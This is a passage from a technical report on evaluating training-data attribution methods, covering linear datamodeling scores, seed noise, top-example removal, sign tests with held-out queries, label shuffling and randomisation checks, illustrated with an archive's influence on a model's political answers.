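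With real models, step 2 takes nearly all the compute. Vary and colleagues trained a small image classifier (ResNet-9) on 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 models in total. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2. Each of these language models took 8,000 training runs. All these models are tiny by current standards, because training a large model thousands of times would take too much compute.

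On WikiText-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464 with five retraining seeds per subset. Earlier work had reported 0.468 ± 0.015 for the same setup. These values are far above chance, but a correlation of about 0.5 means that the predictions account for only about a quarter of the variation between subsets.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used *dattri*, a software library for attribution, to compare nine methods. For logistic regression, every method had a better LDS than random. For neural networks, only TRAK did much better than random. TracIn, gradient similarity and influence functions computed with LiSSA did somewhat better, and influence functions with an explicitly computed Hessian did no better. These results show that a method that works well on a simple model may not work well on a neural network. The benchmark is two years old, so it's a poor guide to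 which method is best now.

### How training noise lowers the LDS

The retrained models in step 2 differ because of both their subsets and their seeds. Differences due to seeds lower the LDS of even a perfect method, because no influence score can predict them. Analysts therefore average over several seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues calculated how much noise remains.

Let λ be the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. If the analyst averages R seeds per subset, the noise adds λ/R to every unit of real variance in the retrained outputs. It doesn't change how those outputs vary together with the predictions, because the noise has nothing to do with the predictions. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

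observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For CIFAR-10 the typical ratio was 3.43, so changing the seed mattered a good deal more than changing which half of the images the model saw. The ratios were 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. For a method with a true correlation of 0.5, the formula gives these observed values:

| Dataset | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
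| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 scores 0.24 when tested with one seed, while a method with a true correlation of 0.3 scores 0.28 when tested with twenty. LDS values from papers that used different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable, but the number of seeds affects all methods tested on the same retrained models in much the same way.

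The large difference between the datasets probably comes from where training starts. The CIFAR-10 models started from random weights, while the two language models started from a fixed pretrained model, which leaves less for the seed to change. If so, a company testing scores for pretraining data should expect more noise than these fine-tuning experiments had.

Removing the noise by adding seeds takes a lot of compute, since each additional seed means retraining on every subset again. Vary and colleagues propose measuring the noise and subtracting it, which takes only two seeds per subset. Suppose the variance between subsets is 1 and the variance between seeds is 3.43. Averages of two seeds then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.5/√2.715, or 0.30. Two models trained on the same subset differ only because of their seeds, so the analyst can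 estimate the 3.43 from those differences. Subtracting half of it from 2.715 recovers the variance of 1 between subsets, and with it the correlation of 0.5.

In their tests, this method reproduced the standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. It also gets closer to the noise-free value. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of a bias that remained even after averaging twenty seeds. The estimates become unreliable when the noise is very large. If the estimated noise is at least as large as all the variance observed, the basic algorithm returns 0, so an LDS of 0 may only mean that the retrained models were too noisy to test the scores.

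The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, while the standard LDS uses rank (Spearman) correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one to the other by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. A Pearson correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48. Across 220 settings, the average error from this assumption stayed below 0.006.

Using too few subsets also lowers the LDS, even without training noise. With M subsets, the measured Spearman correlation differs from the true value ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1) on average, where τ is Kendall's measure of agreement, which is usually closer to zero. For a normal distribution with a ρ of 0.48, τ is 0.33, so four subsets would give a measured correlation of 0.39 on average. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction for all of them. Vary and colleagues remove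 it with a formula from 1948. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

The influence scores are noisy too, because they depend on which trained model the analyst computed them from. Averaging the scores from several models raises the LDS. If the noise in one model's scores has the same variance as the signal, going from two models to ten raises a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.47. Anyone reporting an LDS should state how many models went into the scores as well as how many seeds went into the retraining, because an analyst with only one model to score can't expect the LDS of a ten-model average.

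### Removing the top-ranked examples

Another test takes a handful of training runs instead of hundreds. Researchers remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number of random examples. *DATE-LM*'s experiment with Italian cheeses was a test of this kind.

Bouadi and colleagues ran this test on their model for tabular data. They ranked all 5,000 synthetic training tasks by influence score, removed the top 5%, and retrained from scratch with the same number of training steps, so the model didn't also get less training. Its ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell by 0.013 on real datasets. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random draws. Removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003, which is within that noise.

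The top 10% should have mattered more than the top 5%, since the additional tasks also had high scores. Removing them lowered performance by only 0.012. Noise could explain this, or the model could have learned much the same things from the remaining tasks. Either way, adding up the scores would have predicted the wrong result.

At 10% removal, influence functions beat random removal by 0.008, while TracIn beat it by 0.002 and TRAK by 0.001. The noise was around 0.004, so the TracIn and TRAK results can't be distinguished from random removal. TRAK had been the strongest method in the *dattri* benchmark two years earlier. The models and data were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a high LDS on one model evidently doesn't guarantee that a method's top-ranked examples matter on another.

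The LDS depends on the scores as a whole, because random subsets contain both high-scoring and low-scoring examples. Removing the top 5% tests only which examples are in that 5%, so a method could pass this test and still give scores near zero to many examples that matter. For a claim of no effect, it would be more informative to remove the examples with scores closest to zero and check whether the behaviour changes.

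### How much scores change between seeds

Before the LDS became common, researchers usually compared influence scores with the effects of removing single examples. The results for neural networks were poor. In the *dattri* benchmark, all nine methods, including those with a good LDS, did about as well as random guessing on this test.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that the true effects were hard to measure. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 images, removed one image at a time, and retrained from ten starting points. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they then tested whether the average effect differed from zero. This test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero. The p-values averaged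 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

These p-values are better read as a rough measure of noise than as exact probabilities, though comparing them between conditions is still informative. If no image had any effect and the test were well calibrated, they would average 0.5, so a mean of 0.692 suggests that the test was too cautious. When all runs started from the same weights and only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for CIFAR-10, so the random starting weights were the larger source of noise. Noise also grew with model size. With fixed starting weights, a vision transformer averaged 0.786 on the digits, compared with 0.025 for the smallest network.

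Nguyen and colleagues found pairs of images with a clear effect in most of their experiments, but such pairs were rare. They recommended trusting attribution only for these pairs.

They also found that stable scores can be wrong. One method, which compares only the directions of gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. It gave nearly the same answer for every seed, although retraining did not. In their main comparison, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. If an auditor reruns an attribution method and gets the same near-zero score, this shows that the method is repeatable but is not evidence that the source had no effect.

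In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out that removing one example from a large dataset changes the results of training only slightly, so the difference between two individual models comes mostly from their random seeds. In a small experiment, they predicted the effects of removing single examples by unrolling the training run. The predictions had almost no correlation with the results of retraining for individual models, but a clear correlation after averaging over many seeds. Poor results on single removals can therefore come from too few training runs rather than from a bad method. This doesn't explain every failure, since Nguyen and colleagues also averaged over seeds and still found no correlation.

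Their broader proposal, distributional training data attribution, is to treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing data changes that distribution. The removal effect in this account of influence is a change in the average output, but removing data can also change how much the output varies between training runs. In one of their examples, which fits a curve to a few points, removing one point moved the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions far less certain. Similarly, a newspaper archive could leave a model's average political answer unchanged while making the answer more consistent between training runs. A claim that the archive had no effect would then be true only if it was about the average.

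The ordinary LDS covers only averages. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest computing versions of it for other features of the distribution, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must be moved to turn one distribution into another. This needs almost no extra compute, because the analyst already has the retrained models.

They also tested whether averaging scores over seeds helps. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and removed the 5,000 images whose removal was predicted to lower the validation loss the most. They chose these images either separately for each seed, from the scores of that seed's model, or once for all seeds, from the average scores of ten models. Both methods improved accuracy, but averaging improved it more. Matching scores to seeds didn't work best because reusing a seed after removing data doesn't repeat the run. The removal changes which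 images end up in which training batch, and small changes early in training can lead to a very different model.

### Measuring influence relative to the noise

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) build the noise into the definition of influence. They imagine training many models with a set of examples and many without it, then recording a result for each model, such as its loss on a query. The set's influence is how easily someone could tell the two groups of results apart. This approach comes from privacy research.

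The score, μ, is the distance between two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1. At a μ of 0, the groups are indistinguishable. At a μ of 1, someone who saw the result of one training run and had to guess whether it included the examples could be right at most 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At 0.1, they could be right 52% of the time. The general formula is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

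where α is the share of runs with the examples that a test wrongly classifies as runs without them, and β is the share of errors in the other direction. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve.

A small μ means that the effect is small compared with the noise, which isn't the same as a small effect. Suppose removing an archive raises the loss on a query by 0.1. Then μ is 1 if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, but only 0.1 if the standard deviation is 1. A developer who plans to train only one model may not care about an effect that is small compared with the noise, but a rights holder would have good reason to object if the developer reported it as no effect.

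Measuring μ directly would mean training hundreds of models, which influence estimates are meant to avoid, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from the checkpoints of a training run. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of a random batch, with and without the examples of interest added. It also trains a second model to cancel out trends the checkpoints share. The result is therefore another gradient-based estimate and is not based on retraining.

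Panda and colleagues compared f-INE with influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on a small network trained on handwritten digits. They retrained the network with the data in different orders and measured how much each method's selected examples overlapped between runs. f-INE was much more consistent than the other three. With the older methods, an image could get a high score if it came early in training and a much lower one if it swapped places with a similar image.

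They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on instructions that included 50 biased examples for each of two topics. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. For each training example, they divided the standard deviation of its scores over three seeds by the absolute value of its average score. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

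That figure probably overstates the advantage for examples with little influence. The ratio becomes huge when an average score is close to zero, and f-INE tends not to produce such scores. It calculates μ at many thresholds and keeps the value furthest from zero, so chance alone can give an example with no influence a noticeable score. For the same reason, an f-INE score's distance from zero isn't evidence of an effect until the analyst knows how large the scores of irrelevant examples usually are.

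One of the biased instructions shows how averaging can produce a misleading score near zero. It asked for a story about Joe Biden's childhood, and the model answer was only subtly negative. LESS gave it a score of 0.04, because the average gradient similarities with and without the instruction were nearly the same. f-INE gave it 2.64 and ranked it among the top 10% of examples, because the similarities differed strongly at a few checkpoints. The two methods' scores are on different scales, but an auditor who used only LESS would have had no reason to look at this instruction. Panda and colleagues didn't retrain with only this instruction removed, so its actual effect is unknown.

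### Stability of scores for whole sources

Scores for whole sources might be more stable than scores for single examples, because some of the noise should cancel. Bouadi and colleagues tested something close to this. They grouped their synthetic tasks by the mechanism that had generated them, such as missing values or planted shortcuts, and averaged the scores within each group. They then correlated the rankings from different seeds and checkpoints:

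| Method | Single tasks | Averages by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped with every method, but only a little. The paper's introduction gives a similar gain, from 0.82 for single tasks to 0.86 for groups by origin, but doesn't name the method. The groups also differ from the sources in most audits, because a task could belong to several groups at once and a mechanism describes the data, not where it came from.

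These correlations are based on the order of the groups. A source can keep the same rank even if its score is slightly positive for one seed and slightly negative for another, so a stable ranking doesn't show whether the source's effect was positive, negative or zero.

A total can also be much noisier than an average. The archive in the previous section has 100,000 articles, with an average score of 0.00001 and a total of 1. If each article's score varies independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2. One seed might give a total of 4 and the next −2. If the articles' errors are positively correlated, the total varies even more. Anyone who reports a source's total should compute it for several seeds and report how much it varies.

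### How a high LDS can hide an error about one source

A method can have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about a small source. In the example with four numbers, suppose a method gives the number 2 a score of −0.01 instead of −0.25. The sums for the six subsets become −0.51, −0.50, −0.01, 0.25, 0.74 and 0.75. Their order hasn't changed, so the LDS is still 1. That score implies the 2 had practically no effect, but removing it moves the mean from 3 to 3.33.

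In larger datasets, a method can be wrong about every example in a source and still predict the outputs of retrained models almost perfectly. Suppose a training set has 100,000 texts whose effects are equal in size and add up. An archive supplies 1,000 of the texts, which all shift the output in the same direction. Of the other 99,000, half shift it one way and half the other. The archive then accounts for 1% of the variance in output between random subsets. If a method gives every archive text a score of zero but scores the rest perfectly, the correlation between its predictions and the outputs is √0.99, or about 0.995. If it instead got only the sign of every archive text wrong, the correlation would still be 0.98.

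Yet removing the archive in this example changes the answer by 1,000 times the effect of one text, while the answers of models trained on random halves of the training set have a standard deviation of only about 158 times that effect. The error barely affects the LDS because a random half nearly always contains about half of the archive, usually between 470 and 530 texts, so none of the retrained models comes close to having been trained without it.

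Near-duplicates make this worse. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 language models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers were unique, while others came in five slightly different versions. Training on a unique answer lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for an answer with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers much more closely. With five versions, a random half omits all of them only about once in 32 draws, so an average over random halves mostly measures the effect of one version when others are present.

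Averaging over queries can hide errors as well. If a method has a correlation of 0.55 on 90 queries and 0.05 on the 10 queries about politics, its LDS is 0.50, but it is nearly useless for the company's claim about political answers. Reporting the correlation separately for the queries the claim covers avoids this problem.

An analyst can also draw the training subsets by source, including or excluding each source as a whole. The test then covers the removal of whole sources, which is what a claim that a source had no effect is about. With many sources, one small source contributes little to the overall correlation, so checking its score requires directly comparing models trained with and without it.

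## Sign tests and held-out tests against randomised labels

Comparing models trained with and without a source takes many training runs. With less computation, an analyst who has only influence scores can check whether the source's scores have the same sign across queries. A sign test counts the estimated effects that go in the predicted direction and calculates how often chance would produce a count at least that high. It can show that the scores contain a real pattern, but it is much less useful for showing that a source had no effect.

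### Running the test

Suppose the newspaper company has 80 political questions, each with one answer that favours the governing party and one that doesn't. The behaviour is how strongly the model prefers the favourable answer, and a positive score means that the archive strengthens this preference. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into two sets of 40, keeping reworded versions of the same question together. Use the first set to explore the scores and choose one source and one behaviour.
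2. Write down the predicted direction, for example that the archive's total scores will be positive.
3. Compute the archive's total score for each of the 40 held-out questions and count the totals with the predicted sign.
4. Compare this count with the counts under random labels.

If 27 of the 40 totals are positive, the one-sided p-value is 0.019, the probability of getting at least 27 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin. If the analyst hadn't chosen a direction in advance, 27 negative totals would have counted as equally strong evidence, so the p-value would double to 0.038.

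Held-out questions are necessary because a search for sources with consistent scores also finds sources whose scores are consistent by chance. Suppose an analyst scores 20 sources on 40 questions, none of the sources has any effect, and their scores are independent of each other. There is a 54% chance that at least one source has 27 or more scores with the same sign. Testing that source on the same 40 questions would give a low p-value even though the source has no effect. New questions remove the luck that came from the first questions, but not the luck from the training run, because both sets of scores come from the same model.

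*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker safeguard. It studies preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. The method groups similar examples and looks for concepts that are more strongly associated with the chosen responses in one group than in the rest of the data. It ranks the group-concept pairs by the size of this difference and keeps only those whose difference has the same sign in both halves of the data.

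Both halves also contribute to the ranking, so neither is held out, and highly ranked pairs almost always pass the check. Let z be a pair's overall difference divided by its standard error. If the two halves are equally large and their errors are independent and normal, a pair has a 68% chance of passing when z is 1, 95% when z is 2 and 99.7% when z is 3. These probabilities are the same whether the difference is real or the largest of thousands of chance results. This is because the signs disagree only if the gap between the two halves' estimates is larger than the size of their sum, and the gap is independent of the sum. The rule removes weak pairs, but it can't replace a test on new data.

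Bhalla and colleagues also have better evidence than the split-half check. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the preference data and compared the predicted change in each concept with the actual change in the model's responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). This supports the method's predictions for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't test whether each group of examples had the effect attributed to it.

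### Shuffling source labels to find the chance level

The coin-toss calculation assumes that a source with no special effect would match half the time, which is often untrue of influence scores. TracIn scores, for instance, don't have to sum to zero, so almost any political text in the training set might get a positive score on these questions. Even when scores sum to zero, many small negative scores can balance a few large positive ones, and most small sources then have negative totals.

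The analyst can measure the actual chance level by shuffling. The scores stay fixed, but the label "archive" goes to a random set of training examples of the same number. The analyst computes the total score of this random archive on each held-out question, counts the matching signs, and repeats the whole process B times. If b of the shuffles have a count at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

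p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

The 1s in the formula count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. They also keep the p-value above zero, since a limited number of shuffles can't provide the certainty that zero would imply.

Suppose the shuffled archives average 24 matches instead of 20. The archive's scores haven't changed, but the real count of 27 is now only three above the chance level, so it is much weaker evidence. If the shuffled counts vary about as much as coin tosses with a 60% chance of heads, 211 out of 999 shuffles would typically reach 27, which gives a p-value of 212/1,000, or 0.21.

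The smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of shuffles. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) tests whether companies' actions predict later changes in quarterly data. Under each of several randomisation schemes, none of 400 shuffles reached the observed result, so every p-value was 1/401, or about 0.0025. These identical p-values can't be used to tell which scheme was the strictest test. If none of 99 shuffles reaches the real count, p is 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval for the true probability that a shuffle reaches it extends to 3.7%.

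A chance level is just as useful for results other than counts of signs. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, once by influence and once by the similarity of their words. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, whereas unrelated rankings would share only 0.1%. The researchers used the absolute values of the influence scores, so their comparison doesn't test whether the documents strengthened or weakened the response.

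### What the shuffles have to preserve

Shuffling the labels is valid only if the real labelling would look like any of the shuffled ones when the source has no special effect. Three differences between sources commonly break this condition.

The first is that texts come in documents. Suppose the archive has 100 articles, each cut into ten blocks with the same score, and that scores vary between articles with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the analyst shuffles whole articles, the total for a random archive has a standard deviation of 100σ. If the analyst shuffles the 1,000 blocks separately, the standard deviation is only about 32σ, because high and low blocks from different articles cancel more often. A real total of 100σ therefore has a p-value of about 0.16 when articles are shuffled and 0.0008 when blocks are. Shuffling blocks can also distort counts of matching signs,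 because an article that pushes many answers in one direction loses much of this combined effect when its blocks end up in different random archives.

The remedy is to move each document as a whole. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which tests whether a classifier has found a real signal, does the same with groups of samples called buckets, giving every sample in a bucket the same new label.

Topic is harder to control for because doing so changes what the test measures. A newspaper archive contains more politics than a random selection of web text, so it will probably stand out on political questions. Shuffling labels only among political articles shows whether the archive differs from other political writing. That helps test a claim about the newspaper's particular slant, but the company can't use it to dismiss an effect of the archive's political content, because removing the archive would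 remove that content too.

Long documents tend to have larger scores because a document's gradient is the sum of the gradients of its tokens (words or parts of words). To account for this, an analyst can sort the documents into ten groups by length and shuffle the labels only within each group. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* uses this approach in one of its schemes, which exchanges whole company histories only between companies with similar levels of activity.

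Too many restrictions can ruin the test, however. If the archive supplies 900 of the 1,000 political articles in the training set, a random archive drawn from those 1,000 contains 810 of the real archive's articles on average. Its count will be close to the real archive's even if the archive has a strong effect. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* shows that a weak randomisation can leave the original result nearly unchanged. The true timing of the companies' actions gave a ROC-AUC of 0.658. Moving all the actions by one quarter still gave 0.627 to 0.675, while moving them by five to eight quarters gave 0.480 to 0.507, close to guessing. An analyst should therefore report how much of the real source remains in a typical shuffled one.

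### How often the test misses a real effect

A test on 40 questions has little power, meaning it often misses effects that exist. The coin-toss version needs at least 26 matches to be significant at the 5% level. If the archive's true matching rate is 60%, the test will reach that threshold only 32% of the time. A true rate of 70% raises the power to 81%. Detecting a rate of 60% with 80% power would require about 160 questions.

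These figures are valid only if the questions are independent, which is unrealistic when all the scores come from one trained model. If random details of the training run happened to give the archive's articles unusual gradients, the scores on many questions would shift together. If matches on any two questions had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the count would rise from 3.2 to 5.4, and the p-value for 27 matches would rise from 0.019 to about 0.12. The 40 questions would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones. Keeping the error rate at 5% would require 30 matches, and the power for a true match rate of 60% would fall to about 15%.

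*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates the influence of 200 training examples on 75 features, using different sets of queries. When the query set included harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, the influence on 72 of the 75 features shifted in the same direction. This would be practically impossible if each shift were an independent coin toss, but the features weren't independent, since one change to the queries moved nearly all of them.

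Shuffling source labels can account for correlation between questions if the analyst applies each shuffle to all 40 questions at once, because the spread of the shuffled counts then reflects that correlation. But the result describes only one trained model, and training again on the same data can produce a different one, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out. The analyst can repeat the calculation on models trained with different seeds and treat each seed as one result, for example by recording whether the archive's count was above its shuffled average. If it was above average for all five of five seeds, the one-sided p-value would be 1/32, or 0.031. Four out of four would give 0.0625, so a sign test over seeds needs at least five trained models to reach the 5% level.

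Sign tests also ignore the size of effects. If the archive strongly affects 5 of the 40 questions and has no effect on the other 35, the test detects this only 16% of the time. It would be much more likely to detect a tiny effect in the same direction on every question.

A sign test can also miss effects that vary between seeds. Panda and colleagues describe two training examples with the same average effect. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing the other raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten. A sign test over seeds would quickly find the first example and usually miss the second. The second matters more to a developer who trains many models and keeps the best one.

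A Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes some account of the size of the differences by ranking them and giving larger ones more weight. Anders and colleagues used it over their 100 queries to test an asymmetry. For OLMo2-1B, 34% of the 100 documents most similar to a query were among its 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar. The p-values were far below 0.05 except near the depths where the two percentages have to be almost equal by definition. The test still treats the queries as independent, though all 100 for each language model used the same trained model and the same documents.

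### Why a source that looks random may still have an effect

Shuffling source labels compares one source with the others, so it can't detect an effect that they all share. Suppose a training set has ten sources of 1,000 texts each, and every text has a TracIn score of +0.001 on each of 40 questions. Each source then has a total of +1 on every question, which gives it 40 matching signs. Any random group of 1,000 texts has the same totals, so all B shuffles match the real count and the p-value is (1 + B)/(1 + B) = 1. This is the weakest possible evidence of an effect, even though TracIn gives every source the same positive influence on the behaviour.

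Because influence-function scores sum to zero at a stationary point, ten equal sources would each get a total of zero even before the shuffling.

Bhalla and colleagues deliberately remove shared effects by comparing each group of examples with all the others instead of with zero. They do this because chosen responses might contain more of some concepts in every group, for instance if they are longer. This is sensible for finding groups that stand out. But if every group increased the model's use of bold text by the same amount, each group's difference would be zero. An auditor who read these zeros as "no effect" would conclude that none of the groups contributed, although together they had caused the change.

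A large result can also be within the range expected from chance. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) study linear regression, where they can calculate the exact effect of removing a set of data points. They test whether the most influential set of a given size has more influence than the most influential set would usually have. This is a higher standard than comparing it with a random set, because the most influential set is selected for its extreme influence.

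Their test sets the suspicious points aside, divides the remaining data into blocks, and finds the most influential set in each block. It then fits a distribution to the influence of these sets, correcting for the blocks being smaller than the full dataset. If the data have heavy tails and the set is small, the right distribution is the Fréchet, which allows for very large influence. Otherwise it is the Gumbel, which makes very large influence less likely.

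In one application, a regression had found that rugged terrain benefits African economies compared with the rest of the world. Removing the Seychelles changed the estimate far more than expected (p < 0.001). But in a regression on 20,800 law school records, removing 77 of them moved a coefficient from −0.041 to +0.112, and the test still classed their influence as normal sampling variation. Those 77 records clearly had an effect, and the test showed only that an effect of this size wasn't unusual for the most influential set.

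Konrad and Kuschnig describe their test as deliberately conservative. It limits false alarms but will miss some sets whose influence is excessive. They designed it to stop people from discarding data too readily, so a developer who used it to clear a source would benefit from each miss. Their method also covers only linear regression, and they say other kinds of model need further theory.

Their analysis of crime data also shows the problem of cancellation. Four data points together had no extreme influence on a coefficient that related race to crime. But removing two of them raised the coefficient by more than 22%, and then removing the other two lowered it by more than 10%. Each pair was excessively influential when tested separately.

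Panda and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a failed test than these examples support. If their test can't tell models trained with a set of examples from models trained without it, they conclude that deleting the set would probably have no statistically significant effect "and so we wouldn't miss it". That is reasonable advice for a developer choosing which data to keep, provided the test had enough power to find effects the developer cares about. But if a failed test counted as evidence for a public claim of no effect, doing fewer training runs would make the claim easier to support. Such a claim needs an equivalence test, which is harder to pass with too little data.

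A sign test whose null hypothesis is agreement can show that two estimates contradict each other, but passing it doesn't show that they agree. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) uses a test of this kind, which rejects the hypothesis that two estimates have the same sign only if the observed signs differ and each estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. If an archive had an influence estimate of +1 for one seed and −1 for another, each with a standard error of 1, the two estimates would pass this test.

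### Retraining on randomised training labels

Shuffling source labels never changes the model. Another relabelling test randomises the labels the model learns from, retrains it, and recomputes the influence scores to check whether the attribution method responds to what the model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected a model's answer. The experimenters randomly reassigned the labels of the training images and trained models until they got more than 95% of those images right. The models could do this only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The experimenters then compared the maps for these models with those for models trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same maps for both, it can't be explaining anything the models learned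 from the link between images and labels.

For a fine-tuning file of questions and answers, the analyst could pair each question with the answer to another question. This keeps the file's words and topics but removes the correct pairings. If a source still has 27 matching signs after retraining on the shuffled file, its count may reflect wording or length instead of what the answers taught. Some effects should survive the shuffling, though, because a file of rude answers may make a model rude whichever questions they are paired with. Ordinary text is harder to randomise because each word is the label for the words before it, so the analyst has to decide which relationship to break.

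Another check replaces the trained model's parameters with random numbers, which requires no retraining. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applied it to methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training examples, and measured the correlation between each method's rankings before and after the replacement. Methods that compare only the raw inputs had a correlation of exactly 1 because they never use the model. Most of the others had correlations close to zero, as they should. But two measures that do use the model had correlations above 0.7 on some datasets, so they would have picked out much the same examples there even if the model had learned nothing.

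Passing or failing a randomisation test does not settle whether a method is accurate. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, and notes that the original tests used attributions without their signs. This matters for a sign test, because a method that reversed every sign after randomisation would appear unchanged if signs were ignored. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that produced new random scores for every model would pass. The analyst should therefore also retrain on the true labels with a new seed, and check that the scores change much less than they do with randomised labels.

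The main obstacle to an exact p-value is that every randomisation takes another training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that retrains models on the same texts in shuffled orders. It trains too few models for an exact p-value, so it measures how many standard deviations the real result is from the shuffled average and treats this as a z-score. It also checks how far the resulting p-values are from exact ones, which matters when there are few models. With five models and normally distributed results, a z-score of 2 has a true one-sided p-value of about 0.07, but the standard normal table gives 0.023.

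Random labels don't necessarily bring an estimate to zero either. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how AI agents use the outcomes of earlier actions, permuted labels within each of 192 blocks of training data, refitted its model five times, and evaluated the fits on true held-out labels. The refits' main estimates had the opposite sign from the original result, so comparing the original with zero would have misjudged the chance level. However, five refits are too few for a strong test, since their smallest possible p-value is 1/6, and the paper treats them as descriptive.

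### Published tests that come close

No published study of training-data influence appears to combine a sign test, held-out queries and randomised labels. Several studies use some of these elements.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, comes closest to a verdict on whole sources with a criterion set in advance. The test uses tabular data such as loan records, in which a source is a table that supplies some of the columns. For each prediction, it combines the influence scores into a ranking of sources and checks whether the top-ranked one is correct. To pass, the method had to beat random choice by 0.10 and the best simple baseline by 0.05. The comparison used 20 held-out seeds and a baseline that ranks sources by the size of the query's gradient:

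| Dataset | Traceprop | Gradient-size baseline | Difference in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.630 | 0.466 | +16.4 | below 0.0001 |
| Home Credit | 0.567 | 0.524 | +4.2 | 0.008 |
| Lending Club | 0.670 | 0.619 | +5.0 | below 0.0000000001 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.481 | 0.503 | −2.2 | 0.034 |

Nautiyal reports that the method met the threshold on three of the four datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Credit result, where the gain over the baseline was 4.2 points, less than the required 5. Readers can notice this discrepancy because the threshold was fixed beforehand. The Bank Marketing result was no longer significant after a correction for testing four datasets, and Nautiyal describes it as the absence of a significant positive effect, not as a negative one. The method uses absolute influence scores, so it can't show the direction of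 a source's effect. A source that ranks low may still have a substantial effect if another source has a larger one.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses fine-tuning to test whether a behaviour moves in the predicted direction when it gives the selected examples more weight, deletes them or rewrites their responses. It then makes the same change to matched random examples and compares the results, because some changes might move the behaviour in the predicted direction whichever examples the researchers choose. A sign test on influence scores can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure whether the behaviour changes.

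The most complete design comes from a study of attention heads, which are components of a language model, rather than training data. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects the heads that seem to carry the effect of evidence and tests them on separate evaluation labels. To find the chance level, it randomises the labels within matched pairs and repeats the entire selection each time, from computing the attributions to choosing the final set of heads. This gives the random trials the same opportunity as the real analysis to find something by luck. The newspaper company would similarly choose a new source and direction on the first 40 questions after every shuffle, then count that source's matching signs on the other 40. This takes little extra compute because the influence scores don't change.

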